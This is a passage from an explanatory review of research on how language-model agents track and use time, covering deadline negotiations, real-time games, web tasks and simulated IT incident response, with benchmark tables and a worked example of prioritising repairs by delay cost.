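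Wang and colleagues point out that the models may just associate "quick" with "brief", without any idea that a shorter answer takes less time to write. The time saved was also small. If an answer takes two minutes, making it 10% shorter saves 12 seconds. However, the users gave no reason for their hurry, so it is hard to say how much faster the models should have been.

In the game BombRush, a model searches an eight-by-eight grid for a hidden bomb, using a signal that gives the bomb's direction and distance. The model has 300 simulated seconds, and every token it writes uses up some of that time. The game displays the time left at each step. In a control version, the model looks for treasure with no time limit. In the hardest version, the bomb moves and the model has to give up a move to get a new signal. Four models played each version 100 times.

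| Model | Found the treasure, no time limit | Found the fixed bomb | Found the moving bomb | Ran out of time, moving bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83 | 89 | 73 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89 | 85 | 66 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 67 | 78 | 74 | 24 |
| QwQ-32B | 97 | 96 | 90 | 10 |

The results for the fixed bomb provide little evidence about whether the models were aware of time, because the time limit was loose. When the models found the bomb, they had more than half of their time left on average, so a model that ignored the clock would usually have succeeded too. The moving bomb was a harder test, and running out of time became the main cause of failure.

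Llama and QwQ wrote less per move as the fixed bomb's countdown ran down. They didn't do this when looking for treasure, so the countdown was probably the reason. Yet all four models wrote more per move on average with a bomb than with treasure, even though writing used up time in the bomb task.

In the moving-bomb game, 63% of Llama's reasoning texts said that time was short, but only 9% said that shorter reasoning would save time. For QwQ, which ran out of time least often, the figures were 91% and 51%. Qwen2.5 almost never mentioned either and ran out of time most often. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from just four models, which also differ in how well they navigate. A model can also save time without writing about it.

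### Keeping to a time and noticing a deadline

AgentTime treats the requested duration as a target, so a run that ends slightly late still counts as on time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list the exact times of 101 of Astra's runs in Codex, and all of them ended after the requested time. For example, when Astra had 20 minutes for a science question, it usually answered after about 20.2 minutes. That suits a request for "a full" 20 minutes, but if the requested times had been deadlines, Astra would have missed all 101. Astra might well have finished earlier if told to answer before the time was up, but the experiment didn't test this.

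AgentTime also told the agents how long they had. An agent needs different knowledge to notice a deadline that it hasn't been told about. Suppose the dismissed London worker asks an agent on 30 November to spend 20 minutes assessing the claim. Judging by its AgentTime results, Astra would work for almost exactly 20 minutes. Those results don't show whether its answer would mention that the worker has to notify Acas by 3 December, because that depends on knowing the date and the law and on thinking to apply them. Fable might take 7 minutes or 57 and still begin its answer by telling the worker to notify Acas that day. With three days left, that answer would help the worker much more than one that took 20 minutes but covered only the merits of the claim.

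If the worker asked at 11:50pm on 3 December, the agent would have to both recognise the deadline and realise that its own thinking was using up the remaining time. If it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, as in Fable's 75-second run, the worker would miss the deadline.

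## Negotiation experiments with a fixed deadline

An agent that knows about a deadline still has to change its behaviour as the deadline gets closer. Negotiation tests this well, because an offer worth refusing with five minutes left may be worth accepting with thirty seconds left. Sehgal and colleagues tested agents on this choice by keeping the negotiation the same and varying the information about time that the agents could see.

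### The hiring negotiation

Two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a job candidate. They negotiate over seven issues, including salary, start date, location and holiday. Each copy has a private table of points for every option and is told to maximise its own total.

On salary and location, one side gains exactly what the other loses. Both sides want the largest training budget. They can trade concessions on start date and holiday. The earliest start date is worth 4,000 points to the manager, while the latest is worth 1,200 to the candidate. Ten days' holiday is worth 4,000 to the candidate, while giving none is worth 1,200 to the manager. If each side gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 4,000 points from these two issues, compared with 2,600 if they choose the middle option on both.

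Either side can walk away and take an outside option worth 4,500 points. Opening offers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides combined, more than twice the total value of their outside options.

The agents have 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message uses time at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, which the agents know. The model's reasoning doesn't count as speech, but the clock keeps running while the model reasons.

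Suppose an agent has an offer worth 10,000 points and expects one more counteroffer to raise it to 10,500. If the agent would get its outside option when time ran out, it should counter only if the chance of running out is below about 8%. If it would get nothing, the threshold is about 5%. The role instructions don't specify which applies, but an agent with 30 seconds left should accept in either case, because a typical counteroffer takes 37 seconds to speak.

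### Clock limits and turn limits

In November 2025, Sehgal and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that then powered ChatGPT, in negotiations limited to 240, 300 or 360 seconds. When they stated the limit only at the start, the agents closed deals in 0, 1 and 11 of 100 negotiations, respectively. When each incoming message began with the number of seconds left, the agents closed deals in 8, 33 and 56 of 100.

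The countdown barely changed the value of the offers or the number of words the agents exchanged, but it made the agents more willing to accept. For offers of equal value under the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were about six times higher with the countdown. Each extra 1,000 points for the receiving side doubled the odds, so the agents also responded to the offers' value.

Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine messages in total. The same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, and in all five failures one side chose its outside option. Five messages of typical length take about 186 seconds to speak, so a deal was possible even under the shortest clock limit.

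Sehgal and colleagues first took this as evidence that the model could negotiate but couldn't track time. The comparison supports the claim that it could negotiate better than the claim that it couldn't track time. A limit on messages is easier to use because an agent can count them and know which one is the last, while an agent with 60 seconds left has to work out whether its reply and the other side's answer will both fit. Poor time tracking alone can't explain why 68% of negotiations failed when the agents could see the seconds remaining.

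### Testing the explanations

Sehgal and colleagues tested a vague reminder by starting each incoming message with "Deadline approaching--act with urgency." The agents closed more deals with this reminder than with a countdown. The difference was clear at the 360-second limit and across the three limits combined. This suggests that the agents lacked more than a measure of the remaining time, which only the countdown gave them.

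The model could therefore settle quickly when something prompted it to, even without the exact time. But the remark included an instruction to hurry and was the same whether 20 or 320 seconds remained, so an agent could close more deals by obeying it without weighing the cost of delay. Giving the same remark to agents with an hour to negotiate would help to show whether they weigh delay or just follow the instruction. An agent that weighs delay would keep looking for a better deal, while one that just follows the instruction would settle early.

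In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues ran two further conditions to test two possible explanations. One was that any repeated mention of time would work, because it would keep the deadline in the most recent part of the conversation. But repeating the original limit at every turn helped little. Both successful prompts, the countdown and the urgency remark, had indicated that the deadline was getting closer, which a repeated "300 seconds" does not.

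The other new condition gave the agents a method for tracking time themselves. Before each reply, they had to estimate how many words had been spoken so far, divide by 2.5 words a second, subtract the result from the time limit and decide what to do. This helped one model more than the countdown did and another model less, but it made GPT-5-mini do worse.

With the original prompt, the model that gained most already had the speaking rate and the whole conversation, which was enough information to estimate the time. But it closed more deals when told to do the calculation.

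GPT-5-mini's result may come from a flaw in the method, which ignores the time a model spends reasoning. In the original experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each message. Its negotiations contained about 150 seconds of speech on average, although the average limit was 300 seconds and 88% of them ended without a deal. So the formula could have shown about half the time remaining when almost none was left. Calculating the remaining time would also have used up some of it.

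Sehgal and colleagues also removed the speaking delay and shortened the time limits. With 30 seconds to negotiate, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 1% to 84%, its largest effect in any of the experiments. With 60 seconds, it raised the share from 83% to 96%, and with two minutes or more, nearly every negotiation succeeded with or without it. Counting words no longer gave the agents a good estimate of elapsed time, because they did not know how fast they were generating text. This may be why the countdown helped so much.

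The paper was first titled *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. The later title replaces "awareness failures" with "fragile temporal adaptation", which fits these results better because the agents sometimes lacked a good measure of time, but they also failed to use information they had, and small changes to the prompt strongly affected whether they settled.

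### Ten model settings

Sehgal and colleagues repeated the main experiment with other models, all from 2025, and tested some of them with reasoning both on and off. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, averaged over the three limits. The last three columns describe the negotiations without a countdown.

| Model | Deals, limit given once | Deals, with countdown | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message |
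|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 | 106 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 | 99 | 1,498 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 141 | 1,792 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 216 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2.9 | 208 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% | 3.3 | 153 | 615 |
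| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0% | 1.3% | 3.2 | 142 | 785 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 49 | 2,555 |

The countdown raised the rate in nine of the ten settings, but only five of the increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rate hardly changed for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, and Claude without reasoning never closed a deal.

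Most of the weak results come from settings in which the agents exchanged very few messages. In the six settings that averaged fewer than 3.5 messages, the agents closed less than 4% of deals even with a countdown. They had little chance to make an offer, hear a counteroffer and accept it, so these settings are poor evidence about whether the models track time.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B spoke for only about 37 seconds per negotiation and spent most of the remaining time thinking. Claude without reasoning spent its time talking. Its average message took 83 seconds to speak, so fewer than three fit into the shortest limit. Both agents' turns were too long for the deadline, but Claude could have saved time by writing shorter messages, while Qwen would have had to limit its reasoning.

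The share of deals closed is also an incomplete measure of success, because an agent that accepts a poor offer to finish in time may do worse than one that walks away. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B closed nearly a third of its deals, but its final offers averaged 9,108 points for the two sides combined, about the same as their outside options. With the countdown, this average fell to 6,457.

A second scenario, about hiring an animator for a start-up, was so hard that the countdown could help only a little. With limits of 240 and 300 seconds, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals with or without the countdown. With the three limits from 360 to 480 seconds, it closed deals in 12 of 300 negotiations with the countdown and in none without it. The instructions also listed the highest possible score as 38,000 points for each side, although the options in each table add up to only 34,000. This mistake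 might have led the agents to hold out for more.

In all these experiments, both negotiators were copies of the same model and saw the same information about time. The results therefore don't show how an agent would do against a person who tracked the time and pressed the agent to decide. OpenAI can also change the model behind the name GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so runs made months apart may have tested different models.

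### How people negotiate near a deadline

People also tend to settle late. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found that agreements in their experiments clustered just before the deadline. This clustering varied less across bargaining situations than other features of the outcome did.

A negotiator loses nothing by holding out if the two sides still settle in time, as the people in those experiments often did. GPT-5.1-chat-latest usually held out until its time ran out.

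This contrast is rough because Sehgal and colleagues did not test people on their task. Two people might also struggle to settle seven issues in four minutes. Sehgal and colleagues cite work by Peter Carnevale and Edward Lawler (1986), in which time pressure led to failed agreements when negotiators cared mainly about their own results, as the agents were instructed to do. The turn-limit results show that the model could reach a deal in a few messages, but only a human comparison would show how unusual its failures under a time limit are.

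*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) compared language-model agents directly with people, though in a cooperative card game. Two players each hold numbered cards that the other can't see. Together they have to play all the cards in ascending order without communicating, so the only clue to the other player's hand is how long that player waits. If the last card played was 20 and a player's lowest card is 35, a long wait suggests that the partner has nothing lower than 35, so the player should play the 35.

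Yang and colleagues tested 150 people and several models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with computer-controlled partners. The best models that received the game as text matched or beat people at getting the cards in order. Like people, they behaved as if the partner's silence were evidence. However, they adapted less than people did to their partner's habits during the game, and their performance depended on how the prompt represented time. The game shows that recent models can draw useful conclusions from elapsed time, but it doesn't test whether they would accept a worse outcome to avoid missing a deadline.

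### Newer models and stated delay costs

No one appears to have published a repeat of the hiring negotiation with the leading models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra kept closely to requested working times in the tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, so it might do better than the 2025 models. But unlike the negotiating agents, it could check a clock at any time in those tests.

The closest evidence on somewhat newer models comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. A buyer who knows the demand for a product negotiates with a seller who doesn't. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both know what share of its profit each side keeps after each round of delay. For example, a buyer who keeps 40% per round has 16% of the profit left if they agree in round three.

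In the main experiment of 2,160 negotiations, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, much as GPT-5.1-chat-latest did under turn limits. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with the 1.25 that Liang and Xu's theoretical model predicts for fully rational negotiators. Losses from delay reduced the share of available profit that the agents captured from 95% to 66%.

The agents took fewer rounds when waiting cost more, averaging 3.39 rounds when both sides kept 90% of their profit each round and 2.63 when the buyer kept only 40%. This reduction was too small to offset the higher cost, and the share of profit lost rose from 25% to 39%. The agents could count the rounds and knew the cost of each one, so difficulty tracking time cannot explain these losses.

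The strongest models from each company also took longer than the weakest, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75. Qwen3-Max's contracts captured 98.7% of the available profit before losses from delay, but the model took 3.75 rounds on average and kept only 50.8% after those losses, less than any of the weakest models.

Some of this delay may have been a bargaining tactic. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, negotiations lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, and the seller's average profit before discounting was $931 instead of $680. Holding out can therefore benefit one side even when it reduces the total value of the deal.

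Giving GPT-5.2 more reasoning effort shortened its negotiations and preserved more of their value. The penalty for each round was the same however long the model reasoned, so extra reasoning added no penalty. In the hiring negotiation, however, time spent reasoning counted toward the deadline. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B closed no deals unless it had a countdown.

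## Experiments in which the world changes while the agent thinks

Most benchmarks pause the task until the model answers. A model can spend ten seconds or ten minutes choosing a chess move and the board won't change, so the delay doesn't affect its score. Several research groups have built games and websites that keep running while the agent thinks. If the agent hasn't chosen an action in time, the environment applies a default one, as in the formal model of real-time decisions.

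### A fatal turn in Snake

In Snake, the player steers a moving snake towards food and away from anything that would kill it. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and a correct decision arrived too late.

- At 0 ms, the model received a description of the board at tick 201. The snake was heading down, and turning left was safe.
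- By 667 ms, the model had not replied, so the snake moved down another square.
- At 824 ms, the model replied "left".
- At tick 203, the snake turned left from its new position, hit a decoy and died.

The reply was at least 157 ms too late. Nothing in the model's reasoning was wrong for the board it had seen.

Pan and colleagues ran six games in two ways, either paused while the model thought or live. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev, a model built for fast decisions, in five of the six games when they were paused. When the games ran live, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. GPT-6.1-sol took an average of 19 seconds to reply, long enough for the snake in one game to move 28 times, while Jev took about half a second. Speed alone was not enough to score well, since ten of the 13 models replied in under a second on average and none of the 13 scored above 16.6.

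### Quick agents, planning agents and AgileThinker

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) introduced Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which has three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, the apples disappear after a while. In Overcooked, the agent makes soup with a scripted partner.

Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens so that the speed of the computer would not affect the scores. The game advanced one step for every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens the agent generated, and fewer tokens per step meant more time pressure. They set the difficulty separately by lengthening the shortest route across the road, adding obstacles for the snake or extending the kitchen counter.

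The experiments compared three designs, all using models from DeepSeek. The quick agent used V3, which doesn't reason at length, and chose one move per step. The planning agent used R1, which reasoned for as long as it needed and then produced a sequence of moves. AgileThinker ran both models at once. R1 kept planning in the background, while V3 chose each move after reading the latest position and whatever R1 had written so far.

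The table shows scores at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result that any agent achieved in that game.

| Game | Tokens per step | Quick agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 32,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Freeway | 4,000 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Snake | 32,000 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Snake | 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Overcooked | 32,000 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
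| Overcooked | 4,000 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

With plenty of time, the planning agent was best at Freeway and Snake. When time was short, it almost always failed because it planned for positions that no longer existed. The quick agent was best at Snake under the tightest limit. It also narrowly beat AgileThinker in the easy versions of Freeway and Snake, where a simple reaction was usually good enough. AgileThinker did best when a game was both hard and fast. At 8,000 tokens per step, going from easy to hard lowered the quick agent's average score from 0.89 to 0.15, but AgileThinker's only from 0.88 to 0.50.

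In one Snake game, for example, the quick agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent recognised the trap, but it was still thinking about the position from two moves earlier. In AgileThinker, V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning about the trap and turned towards a safer apple.

AgileThinker still beat both of the other agents in all three games when Wen and colleagues made its two models take turns, so that together they generated tokens no faster than a single model. Its advantage therefore does not come only from running two models at once. AgileThinker also won when the researchers measured time in minutes instead of tokens and allowed six minutes per step. R1 needed far longer than that for one move in Snake.

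However, AgileThinker doesn't decide how long to think. Wen and colleagues fixed V3's share of each step in advance, and the best share was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. The design avoids the stopping problem by always having a quick answer available. When the researchers instead forced R1 to stop at a limit, its average score was 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, because the interrupted reasoning usually produced no move.

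### Auctions, cruises and board games

*REALTIME-BENCH* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 30 web tasks and 20 games. In one web task, the agent must win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. The agent gets at most one screenshot a second.

Tang and colleagues tested 12 models in real time. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 44% of tasks in its best run and 36% in all three runs. They then ran six of the models with two other clocks. One paused the task while the model generated its answer. The other moved the task forward one second for every 64 tokens the model generated, including its reasoning, so faster hardware gave no advantage. The instructions included this rate.

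The table shows the percentage of the 50 tasks that two of the models completed at low and high reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | Paused | 64 tokens per second | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70 | 30 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60 | 54 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70 | 34 | 24 |

High effort helped all six models when thinking took no time. When every token used up time, Claude completed seven fewer tasks at high effort and Gemini ten fewer, but Kimi-K3 still improved, from 24% at low effort to 36% at high effort.

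Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra read the record of each failed real-time run and choose one main cause. It labelled 2,326 failures and attributed 41% of them to three problems with time.

In 19% of the failures, the agent deliberated too long. Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing the board game Gomoku, noted that it had ten seconds to move but kept rechecking the coordinates. It generated 1,501 tokens in 12.5 seconds and ran out of time. Tang and colleagues explain the general problem using Tetris, where a player can compare placements while a piece is high above the stack but has to stop early enough to move it into position.

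In 13%, the agent acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead, with solid road to its right. It chose to wait one second and crashed.

In 9%, the agent missed a change. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop sales for two cancelled cruises. It did so, but an update then reopened sales for one of them. The next screenshot showed 14 places for sale. The agent waited ten seconds and moved on, so customers could still book a cancelled cruise.

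Most of the other failures were unfinished runs with no clearer cause, or errors such as clicking in the wrong place. The percentages are based on labels that one AI model assigned from the records, with only one label per run even when a run had several problems.

Tang and colleagues also had 27 people try the tasks. They completed 72% of the games, compared with 32% for the best agent, but only 7% of the web tasks, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers suggest that people needed more time to understand the web tasks' unfamiliar rules, although participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. A low score in real time may therefore reflect a hard task as well as poor use of time, so it needs to be compared with the score on a paused version.

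### Slowing the same game down

*GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) made that comparison with 100 small visual games, which AI agents built and checked. Each game can run at normal speed, slowed down or paused, and each has a second version that poses the same problem without requiring the player to act in real time. In one game, the player enters a code by clicking the keys of an on-screen keyboard that keeps rotating. In its second version, the keys stay still while the agent decides.

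At the hardest level, GPT-6 Astra with very high reasoning effort passed 9% of the games at normal speed and 66% of the twins. Slowing the games raised its pass rate to 17% at 1/4 of normal speed, 48% at 1/16 and 57% at 1/64, and pausing them raised it to 75%.

Pausing also raised the pass rate of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper and weaker model, from 6.0% to 29.8% across all five difficulty levels. Luna still failed most of the paused games, so a lack of time explains only some of its failures.

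The paused results slightly overstate the effect of time, because pausing also gave the agent more information. A paused game returned three to six consecutive frames, which show how things are moving, while a live game returned a single screenshot. In the slowed games, which don't have this problem, extra time alone raised Astra's pass rate from 9% to 57%.

At normal speed, Astra did about as well with low reasoning effort (8%) as with very high effort (9%). The extra reasoning helped only when there was time for it. Very high effort scored 57% at one-sixty-fourth of normal speed, compared with 42% for low effort, and 75% in the paused games, compared with 58%. One of the paper's two authors played 20 of the games for the first time at normal speed and passed nine.

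Aggarwal and Welleck then let the agents write and run code, which could take screenshots and click without waiting for the model's next reply. Astra's pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31% at very high effort, and from 8% to 14% at low effort. Luna's rose from 1% to 5%. In the keyboard game, Astra wrote a program that found each moving key in a screenshot and clicked it within 200 milliseconds.

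Code helped much less in the twins, where it raised Astra's pass rate from 66% to 74%, so most of the larger gain probably came from faster reactions. Astra reasoned in advance and wrote a fast program to handle the urgent part. This is close to the theoretical advice for emergencies, when a stored rule can be better than fresh analysis. It works only if the agent can predict what the program will need to do. In a game about tilting a board to guide a ball, Astra wrote a similar program and still failed.

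### Too slow, or a poor judge of when to stop?

An agent can miss a window for action because even its shortest useful deliberation takes longer than the window lasts. It can also miss one because it misjudges how long to think and continues when an earlier answer would have been better.

Slowing or pausing the environment tests whether the agent is too slow. If its results don't improve, lack of time wasn't the problem. If they do improve, slowness is a possible cause, but so is overthinking, because the agent loses no time by overthinking while the environment is paused. In Gym-Anything-RT, slowness is the better explanation. If Astra had mainly been overthinking, lowering its reasoning effort should have helped at normal speed, but it didn't.

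Realtime-Bench's token clock gives better evidence about judgement because hardware speed doesn't affect it. An agent set to high effort can still stop early. If Claude and Gemini had stopped whenever further thought was no longer worth the delay, they should not have lost seven and ten tasks respectively at high effort. The high setting is partly responsible, since it is itself an instruction to think more, but the models had the conversion rate between tokens and seconds and still did not compensate enough.

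In the Gomoku game, Gemini knew the time limit but spent its last seconds checking coordinates it had already worked out. Three models that always respond quickly showed a different weakness in Realtime-Bench. Acting or waiting at the wrong moment accounted for 26% of their failures, while deliberating too long accounted for only 0.7%.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways. They tested each version on a variant of Frogger that none had trained on, in which a frog has to cross a road and return to where it started. The traffic moved each time the model generated 50 tokens. The version trained on games that paused while it thought never won, and every loss happened while it was still thinking. A version that had to move within 50 tokens won 24% of its games and lost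 the rest through bad moves. The version trained on games that continued while it thought won 69%.

All three versions generated tokens under the same clock, so hardware speed cannot explain the gap. Brevity alone cannot explain it either, because the version with the fixed limit was always brief. The most successful version let some steps pass while it thought and made far fewer bad moves. It was also the only version that received new positions while it was still thinking. In a similar test on Snake, however, Schneider and colleagues found that receiving updates mid-thought added only about 5 points out of 100 at the same speed, while training with the clock running added more than 50. Training may also have made the model's reasoning more efficient in general, so some of the improvement may not come from better judgement about when to stop. The result also comes from a single small model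 playing simple games.

Faster hardware would shorten the delays but would not change how the agents reason. At twice the speed, Gemini would have made its Gomoku move in about six seconds, within the limit, but its habit of rechecking would have made it late again under a five-second limit. In the driving game, Astra would still have decided to wait, but would have reached that decision earlier.

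### From seconds in a game to months in a legal claim

These experiments provide little evidence about how an agent would handle a limitation period. In the games, the agent's own thinking time causes the harm, which appears on the screen within seconds. The live instructions in both Gym-Anything-RT and Realtime-Bench also state that time is passing. With a limitation period, the larger risk is usually the time a user lets pass while following the agent's advice, which these games do not measure.

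Aggarwal and Welleck's definition of a real-time task excludes such cases. The situation itself has to change in a way that makes an available action less valuable, and having less time before a deadline doesn't count. They also leave open whether skill at their small games would carry over to complete games or physical equipment, and legal advice is much less like those games than either of these.

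## Simulated operations: incidents, deliveries and due dates

When an online shop breaks down, it loses sales every minute until someone repairs it. The harm builds up more slowly than in real-time games but faster than in most legal claims, and an engineer may face several outages at once. Researchers have simulated this kind of work, as well as businesses that must order stock ahead or finish jobs by a due date.

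### Time to detect and time to repair

Engineers usually measure how long it takes to notice a fault (time to detect) and to get the service working again (time to repair). *AI for IT Operations (AIOps) on Cloud Platforms* (2023) adds the time to triage, which covers the immediate response to an incident. A shop that depends on the service loses money from the start of the fault until the service is working again.

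Some benchmarks leave this loss out. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays recorded snapshots of 754 incidents, so nothing gets worse while the agent investigates. AIOpsLab and ITBench (both 2025) use live systems, but *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) criticises AIOpsLab for scoring detection, diagnosis and repair as separate tasks. It also criticises ITBench because a program that keeps restarting parts of the system can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems without fixing the fault.

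SREGym has 90 failures in live systems. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and then repair the fault. The table shows results without added distractions.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Mean time to diagnose | Mean time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 293 s | 702 s |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 114 s | 771 s |
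| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 176 s | 376 s |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 675 s | 1,349 s |

Codex took about half as long as Claude Code on average but repaired fewer faults. The average times favour agents that fail quickly, because a run that reaches the time limit counts as 1,800 seconds, while a failed repair submitted early seems to count only for the time it took. Codex failed in 36% of its runs, so its average would be at least 653 seconds if every failure counted as 1,800 seconds.

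When a repair fails, the shop's losses continue. If successful runs took about the average time and every failure left the service down for the full 30 minutes, Codex would average about 15 minutes of outage and Claude Code about 16, so most of Codex's lead would disappear.

Even after a wrong diagnosis, the agents repaired the fault 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent and the distractions. Stratus, which can undo a failed change and try again, had the highest repair rate. This supports the theoretical advice to stop the loss first with a reversible step and finish the analysis afterwards.

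Clark and colleagues also found that agents tended to settle on the first plausible problem they saw. In one case, the fault was a missing setting in a shop's front end, but Stratus and Claude Code never inspected the front end in any run, and Stratus blamed a low memory limit elsewhere. The agents typically ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before changing anything, so they had time to look further and weren't simply rushing.

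### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a live application, either an online shop or a train-booking service, while about 60 faults arrived over an hour. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, and about six were active at once. The agent ran every two minutes for up to 110 seconds.

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, including one that follows fixed rules without a language model. None repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. With Kimi K2.5, the methods that recognised many faults typically took two and a half to just over three minutes to do so. The few successful repairs typically took 7 to 13 minutes. These repair times exclude faults that an agent failed to repair, so they understate how long the problems would have lasted.

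Slowness explains some of the failures, since a four-minute fault gives an agent only about two chances to act. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It then made the correct repair, returning the service to its previous version, but only two minutes before the fault ended, which was too late for the repair to take effect. In another application with the same type of fault, Keep-agent made this repair three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered.

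The agents also chose the wrong remedies. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, 44 of them aimed at faults it never repaired. It repaired half the faults in shorter runs that had only five, all of which stayed active until the end unless repaired. Those runs also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from having more time per fault.

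As more faults arrived, most agents wrote more reports but made few additional repairs. ReAct's reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per run. No agent averaged more than 5.3 attempts per turn to change the system in any ten-minute period.

### What a minute of outage costs

Neither Clark and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues describe telling the agent what a minute of outage costs. In SRE-Marathon, alerts are marked "critical" or "warning", and the agent can look up how many requests arrive and how many fail. If a shop receives ten requests a second and 20% fail, 120 fail each minute. An agent could use such figures to rank faults by how many people they affect, but it would still have to guess whether a failed payment matters more than a failed search.

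After each run, Tian and colleagues calculate the harm to users by counting the requests that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds. Their main score, however, gives every fault the same weight and every repair the same credit, regardless of when it happens. An agent could therefore improve its score by repairing easy faults while a harder one stopped all sales.

One SREGym problem involves priorities, because it combines a fault that makes users' requests fail with one that disables a monitoring tool users never see. The benchmark's main measures record whether the agent diagnosed and repaired the failure and how long it took, but not which fault it worked on first.

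Human operators appear to set priorities of this kind. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve, because teams often left them open. High-severity incidents took longer than medium ones, which the study attributes to the extra investigation they usually need.

### Which incident to repair first

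Suppose an agent can repair only one incident at a time and three are waiting, reported in this order.

| Incident | Cost per hour of delay | Repair time | Cost per hour divided by repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow internal reports | £100 | 1 hour | 100 |
| Failing checkout | £600 | 4 hours | 150 |
| Broken search | £400 | 2 hours | 200 |

If the costs are steady and the repair times are known, the agent should start with the incident that has the highest number in the last column. Scheduling theorists call this Smith's rule. For example, repairing search first delays the checkout repair by two hours, which costs £1,200, while repairing the checkout first delays the search repair by four hours, which costs £1,600.

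The best order is therefore search, checkout, reports. Search is down for two hours, the checkout for six and the reports for seven, so the total loss is £800 + £3,600 + £700 = £5,100. First come, first served costs £5,900, which is £800 more. Fixing the system with the highest hourly cost first costs £5,500, as does doing the shortest repair first.

A temporary fix can change the order. If undoing the latest update would restore the checkout in ten minutes, the agent should do that first. The total loss would fall to about £1,280, and the permanent repair could wait until the other two were finished.

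The agent doesn't need exact repair times to put the repairs in order. The agents in AgentTime usually overestimated their own running time, but overestimating every repair by the same factor doesn't change the order. A deadline can override the rule. If the internal reports were due at a regulator in 90 minutes, the agent would have to repair them first.

### Waiting for a delivery

An agent running a business also has to order goods early enough for them to arrive when it needs them. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agents ordered stock by email and received an expected delivery date. The goods might arrive later that day, and the agent received another email when they did.

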